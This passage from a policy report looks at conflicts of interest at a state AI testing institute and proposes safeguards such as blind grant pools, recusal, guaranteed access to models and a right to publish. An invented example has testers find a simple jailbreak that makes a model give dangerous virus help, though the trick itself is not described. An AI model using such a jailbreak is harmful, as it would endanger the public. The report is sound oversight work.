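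Comparisons of drug safety before and after the 1992 law have given mixed results. In 2005, Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of safety withdrawals. In 2014, Cassie Frank and colleagues counted both black-box warnings and withdrawals over a drug's first 16 years or less on the market. They found 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. But drugs and the methods for detecting side effects also changed over this period, so neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of the fees.

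*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, is more helpful because it studies deadlines that no company paid for. Regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of the month and before major holidays. These drugs, too, had more reports of serious side effects. This suggests that the FDA's problem, if it has one, comes from rushing to meet deadlines and would exist even if taxpayers covered the whole budget. The industry's money matters because it is the reason the FDA agreed to many of its deadlines.

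Deadlines may still be worth having, because patients also die waiting for good drugs. A regulator under no time pressure may let that happen, partly because the people harmed by delay are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug. None of these studies shows that reviewers favoured a company because it had paid a fee.

AISI's testers face the same pressure, as they did with GPT-6 Astra, even though they receive no fees. Drug reviewers are in a stronger position because a company has to wait if the FDA misses its target.

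### Compulsory fees, voluntary contributions and hired auditors

People often describe all these arrangements as industry funding, but they give a company very different ways to respond to an unwelcome result.

| | Compulsory fee | Contribution a company can withdraw | Payment to an evaluator the company chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Drug companies and the FDA | The football league and NIH | Gujarat's plants and their auditors before the reform |
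| What an unhappy company can do | Lobby for better terms at the next renewal | Stop paying | Hire someone else |
| Most likely distortion | Hurried decisions, and priorities that suit the industry | Less research on subjects the funder dislikes | Lenient reports |
| Nearest equivalent in AI | The proposed industry-funded US testing body, once participation became compulsory | Company money for AISI's grants; voluntary access to models | Auditors hired under the White House Accord |

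The share of a budget that comes from companies is therefore a poor measure of their leverage. Drug companies pay for more than three-quarters of the FDA's drug reviews, yet no manufacturer can punish the agency for a rejection by withholding fees. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds, but it could have given nothing, and it could refuse if AISI asked again.

Company contributions to an AI grant pool are the same kind of funding as the football league's gift. They put the research more at risk than the testing, because a company could decline to support a project it disliked, while AISI's testers don't depend on the money.

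Voluntary access to models involves no money, but a developer can withdraw it much as it could withdraw funding. This access is a more serious source of pressure than the grants because it goes directly to the people who judge the developer and because the Treasury can't replace it.

Giving AISI access to a model is also somewhat like hiring an auditor, since a developer that dislikes AISI's reports can take its next model to other testers and still say that outsiders have tested it. The comparison is limited because Gujarat's auditors needed clients to earn a living, while AISI's staff get paid whether or not a developer cooperates. But AISI's managers know that an institute without models to test would soon lose much of its influence and its reason to exist.

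A legal duty to provide access to models would make that access more like a compulsory fee. Developers would still try to influence the terms, for example by asking Parliament to limit tests to two weeks. The FDA's history suggests the terms could matter as much as who pays. But the lobbying would at least happen before anyone knew which model would fail, and in a process the public could follow.

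The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to the auditors that American AI companies have agreed to hire. One proposal in Congress would require such auditors to have a licence, which they could lose for bad work. Gujarat's auditors needed a certificate, which the board could take away, yet nearly a third of their readings were false passes. A licence probably does little unless someone regularly repeats the auditors' tests and compares the results.

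Test results are harder to reproduce for AI models than for chimney emissions. Engineers using the same equipment at the same outlet should get similar readings a few days apart, while two honest teams trying to break a model's safeguards may get different results because one of them had a better idea. A discrepancy would therefore be weaker evidence that an auditor had cheated, and basing an auditor's pay on it would be risky. Governments could start by assigning auditors to companies, which does not depend on exact measurement.

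## Safeguards for an institute that keeps more than one role

Government auditors have long had a problem like AISI's. An audit office may advise a department on a new payments system and later have to audit the payments. The US Government Accountability Office, which writes the standards for American public auditors, allows some of these combinations. In its rulebook, the Yellow Book, it tells auditors to look for threats to their independence, reduce them where possible, and otherwise turn down the work.

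### Name the threat, judge its size, then reduce it or refuse

The procedure has four steps:

1. Auditors name the threat. Self-interest means that they stand to gain or lose from the result, and self-review means judging their own earlier work. Familiarity means that they have grown too close to the people they audit. Undue influence is outside pressure, such as a threat to replace them.
2. They judge how large the threat is, alone and together with any others. The test is whether a reasonable, informed outsider would doubt their objectivity.
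3. They apply a safeguard, such as giving the audit to staff who had no part in the advice, and record why it is enough.
4. If no safeguard is enough, they refuse the work or stop it.

For AISI, the first two steps might produce something like this:

| Threat | Where it arises at AISI | Likely size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | Managers want companies to keep contributing to the grants | Small, because the money does not pay the testers |
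| Self-review | Testers judge methods that AISI funded or safeguards it advised on | Medium, and growing as the grants finish |
| Familiarity | Staff come from developers, write papers with them and may go back | Medium, mostly for managers |
| Undue influence | A developer or a foreign government can hold back the next model | Large |

No other British body could take over the test from AISI, but AISI could still take the fourth step by keeping the test and refusing the job that conflicts with it. For example, it could turn down a donation from a company whose model it is testing, or decline to help design a safeguard that it expects to assess.

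The Yellow Book also covers audit offices that must by law do two incompatible jobs, and it requires them to disclose the remaining threat to their independence in the audit report. AISI could do the same with very little effort by stating in a few lines of each test report what the developer has given to the grant fund and whether AISI advised on the model's safeguards.

### What recent standards ask of AI evaluators

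The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, produced AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating advanced AI. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and don't accept payment that depends on the result (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that people should also withdraw from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

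Brundage and colleagues themselves propose a looser rule on shares. Lead auditors should own none directly in the company they audit, but other team members may if they disclose them, because many experts own shares in developers and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client. Other fields often cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's total, though AI may need a higher cap because there are so few developers.

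They also want auditors to keep auditing strictly apart from consulting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before Enron's collapse in 2001. It earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and it audited work it had helped to design.

Kalkar and colleagues would bar independent verification organisations (private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems) from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They would also bar whoever approves the evaluators from running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal might require AISI both to test models and to decide which British testing firms are good enough, which the second rule would forbid.

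A workshop of 22 experts on modelling AI risks similarly held that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports this view, calls it an "obvious caveat".

Taken literally, this would end AISI's work as a constructive partner. But Brundage and colleagues point out that penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computers, can work with a client through several rounds of repairs and still be tough critics. AISI could sensibly draw the line between reporting a fault and designing the repair. Telling a developer that a safety filter fails when users write in Welsh is still testing, but if AISI's staff write the new filter, somebody else should test it.

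### Rules for private evaluators and a state institute

None of the AI Evaluator Forum's founding members is a state institute. Brundage and colleagues count government bodies among possible auditors, but they assume a paying client in much of their advice on money. Some of the rules therefore fit AISI better than others.

| Rule | How it fits AISI |
| --- | --- |
| Payment must not depend on the result | AISI already complies, because the state pays its testers |
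| No client should provide a large share of revenue | Badly. OpenAI gave about 21% of the main grant fund, above the usual limit, but the sum equals only 8.5% of AISI's annual budget, which is below it |
| Lead auditors own no shares in the company | Well, without any change |
| No advisory work for companies under evaluation | It clashes with AISI's official role as a partner to developers |
| Companies should not choose their own evaluator | Partly. Developers don't appoint AISI, but they can refuse it |

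These rules are least helpful against pressure from ministers, who can change AISI's remit, budget and leadership. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, is a better model for resisting that pressure. EU law makes independence one of EFSA's basic operating principles, and the European Parliament comments on how EFSA handles conflicts of interest when it reviews the agency's spending each year. A committee of MPs could start a similar yearly review of AISI without a new law.

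State institutes have not yet issued their own guidance on independence. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, published advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers how to choose, run and debug tests, but has no section on independence.

### Blind pools and a limit on each donor

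A blind pool breaks the link between a donor and a project. Companies pay in before the call for proposals opens, and neither the selectors nor the researchers know whose money pays for which grant, though the list of donors stays public. This goes further than the common budget of the Health Effects Institute, and a researcher with an unwelcome result doesn't have to fear a particular funder.

Donors of computing credits are hard to keep anonymous, because Amazon's credits, for example, work only on Amazon's computers. Credits are also less secure than cash, because the provider can withdraw them. For that reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classes evaluators who rely on a provider's credits as only partly in control of their infrastructure. AISI could ask for cash and buy the computing itself, but companies would probably give less, since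 credits cost them less than their stated value.

Who runs the pool also matters. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the first members. Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory and give the money to a separate administrator that neither companies nor evaluators would help govern. Their version is safer because a company couldn't leave, but it would need legislation.

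Capping each company's share of a fund makes the fund less dependent on any one company. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Under a 10% cap, with other contributions unchanged, it could have given only about £2.4 million, and the fund would have lost enough money for roughly seven average grants. Under a 15% cap, the loss would have been about four grants. A cap would not help if several companies wanted the same thing, which is likely when they all dislike a proposed line of research.

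### Recusal, separate teams and waiting periods

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, exclude people with financial conflicts from their committees with rare exceptions. They tell candidates that finding a conflict "is not an assessment of the individual's behavior or character". AISI could treat recusal the same way, because people declare their interests more readily when doing so doesn't suggest they have done something wrong.

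Recusal deprives the institute of the recused person's expertise. The loss is small when an adviser sits out one grant decision, as Yoshua Bengio could have done for LawZero, but much larger when the person is a senior manager. A director who withdrew from everything involving OpenAI could do little of the job.

Separating the grant and testing teams would address self-review, because testers would not screen proposals or help rewrite them. Grant staff would not see test results before publication, so they could not discuss a bad result with a company they were asking for money. But the grant team would need its own researchers, and it would know less about which tests were failing. Both teams would still report to the same director. One remedy is to give the head of testing a fixed term, the final word on test reports and no responsibility for grants.

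Waiting periods, often called cooling-off periods, apply to people changing jobs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from rotation, in which evaluators take turns at different companies. A waiting period reduces the temptation to soften a report in the hope of a job, while rotation stops evaluators from growing too close to one company's staff. Waiting periods make recruitment harder, and rotation means that each new tester has to learn the developer's systems.

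People in this field change employers often. Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement California's AI law, credits 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, one had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to a California state office. A long ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined. If AISI adopted a similar rule, it could ease the burden by paying people while they wait. For people moving the other way, Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has just left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit instead of leading it.

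Burnham's idea of placing experts inside AI companies would make familiarity a larger threat. Charnock et al. recommend that colleagues who work elsewhere regularly review such experts' findings.

### Guaranteed access, a right to publish and outside review

Guaranteed access is the most valuable safeguard because it deals with the largest threat. Even without a law, AISI and a developer could agree before each test which systems and staff the testers may see and how they can ask for more. Charnock and colleagues argue that such an agreement makes it harder for a developer to restrict access once the findings are unfavourable. But the developer could still refuse to sign the next agreement, so only a legal duty would remove the threat.

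Evaluators can also make refusing access less attractive. Kalkar and colleagues would let them report "insufficient evidence" as a result in its own right, and would send disputes over access to binding arbitration. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company. AISI could start reporting "insufficient evidence" now, but should be careful about counting refusals against companies, because the White House may be the one refusing. Guaranteed access also has drawbacks, including tighter security, delays over disputed requests and probably less candour from engineers.

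A right to publish protects the findings after the test. In Charnock and colleagues' version, the developer reads the report first and may remove sensitive details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluators keep editorial control and say whether the cuts affect their conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted something close to this when they gave METR confidential information for a report on AI risks and let it publish without needing their approval.

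AISI would need the same right against ministers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default. But a detailed report can help an attacker, or help a developer train its next model to pass the tests, so AISI would have to delay or withhold some details.

Outside review is the best check on reports that AISI does not publish. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body re-examine a random selection of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and those that attract credible complaints. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto them. A developer could give the reviewers facts without helping to write their conclusions, as in the accident board's party system. But developers would have to give a second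 team access to their models, and many qualified reviewers would already know AISI's staff.

### An invented example: a serious flaw and a payment due in June

In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield has promised £10 million to a state institute's £50 million grant pool. It has paid half and owes the rest in June. In May, two weeks before Larkfield releases its next model, the institute's testers find a simple trick that gets round the safeguards. The model then gives detailed help with making a dangerous virus. Larkfield promises a fix, but asks the institute to call the flaw "moderate" because few users would discover the trick. No law requires Larkfield to let anyone test its models.

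Without safeguards, one director runs both the tests and the grants. Larkfield's head of policy phones about the report and mentions, truthfully, that the finance department is reviewing the June payment. The director thinks of the ten research teams waiting for that money and asks the testers whether "serious" is the right word. The testers, who had wondered about it themselves, change it to "moderate". The public summary mentions weaknesses that the developer is addressing, and the same text goes into the minister's briefing. Although nobody has made a threat or told a lie, Larkfield releases the model on time with a fix that nobody outside the company has checked.

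**Firewalls.** The institute accepts money only in advance, so Larkfield paid all £10 million before the tests began and cannot threaten to withhold it. The head of testing, who has nothing to do with grants, keeps the rating of "serious". Larkfield may remove details of the trick that exploits the flaw from the report, but it may not remove the rating. The minister gets the full version, and the public gets the edited one once Larkfield has fixed the flaw. The firewalls protected this report, but in the autumn Larkfield gives its next model to a different tester, so the institute now has a reason to worry that its next report could also drive a company away.

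Under **structural separation**, a different organisation runs the grants, still taking Larkfield's money in instalments. Larkfield cancels the June payment, which hurts ten research teams but not the testers, who again use the word "serious" in their report. One of the ten teams has been working on a defence against this trick. In a single institute, a tester might have heard about it from a colleague, but the two organisations have no agreement on sharing unpublished flaws and take seven weeks to sign one. Meanwhile, Larkfield releases the model with a weaker fix. Larkfield can also still withhold its next model from the testers, because separating the grants gave nobody a right to test it.

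Separation and firewalls led to the same test report. Separation would have mattered more if the director had overruled the head of testing, because a firewall can forbid that but can't always prevent it.

### What separation costs

Splitting an institute would divide a small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI at specialised non-profits and state institutes. Each half would need people who can tell a good method from a bad one, as well as its own managers, lawyers and secure computers. A small team could lose all its expertise in a subject, such as attacks on biological safeguards, if one or two people left. Also giving specifications and evaluation to different bodies, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, would spread the same people more thinly.

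Researchers and testers would learn from each other more slowly if they worked in separate organisations. Testers find out which safeguards fail, and researchers need to know this to choose their next problem. The researchers' results in turn give testers better methods. Congress gave the nuclear regulator its own research office partly because regulators had struggled to get the experiments they needed. Two AI organisations could lend each other staff and share unpublished results, but each arrangement would restore a channel of influence that separation was meant to remove. A firewall within one institute would also slow learning, but less so, because a single director can quickly allow an exception for a dangerous flaw.

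Finally, separation could weaken the testers' position with companies. AISI can offer developers a connection to its research programme in return for voluntary access, which a body that only tested models could not do. A developer could also support the grant-maker for the good publicity while refusing the tester. This problem would mostly disappear if the law guaranteed access, because the testers would no longer have to persuade developers.
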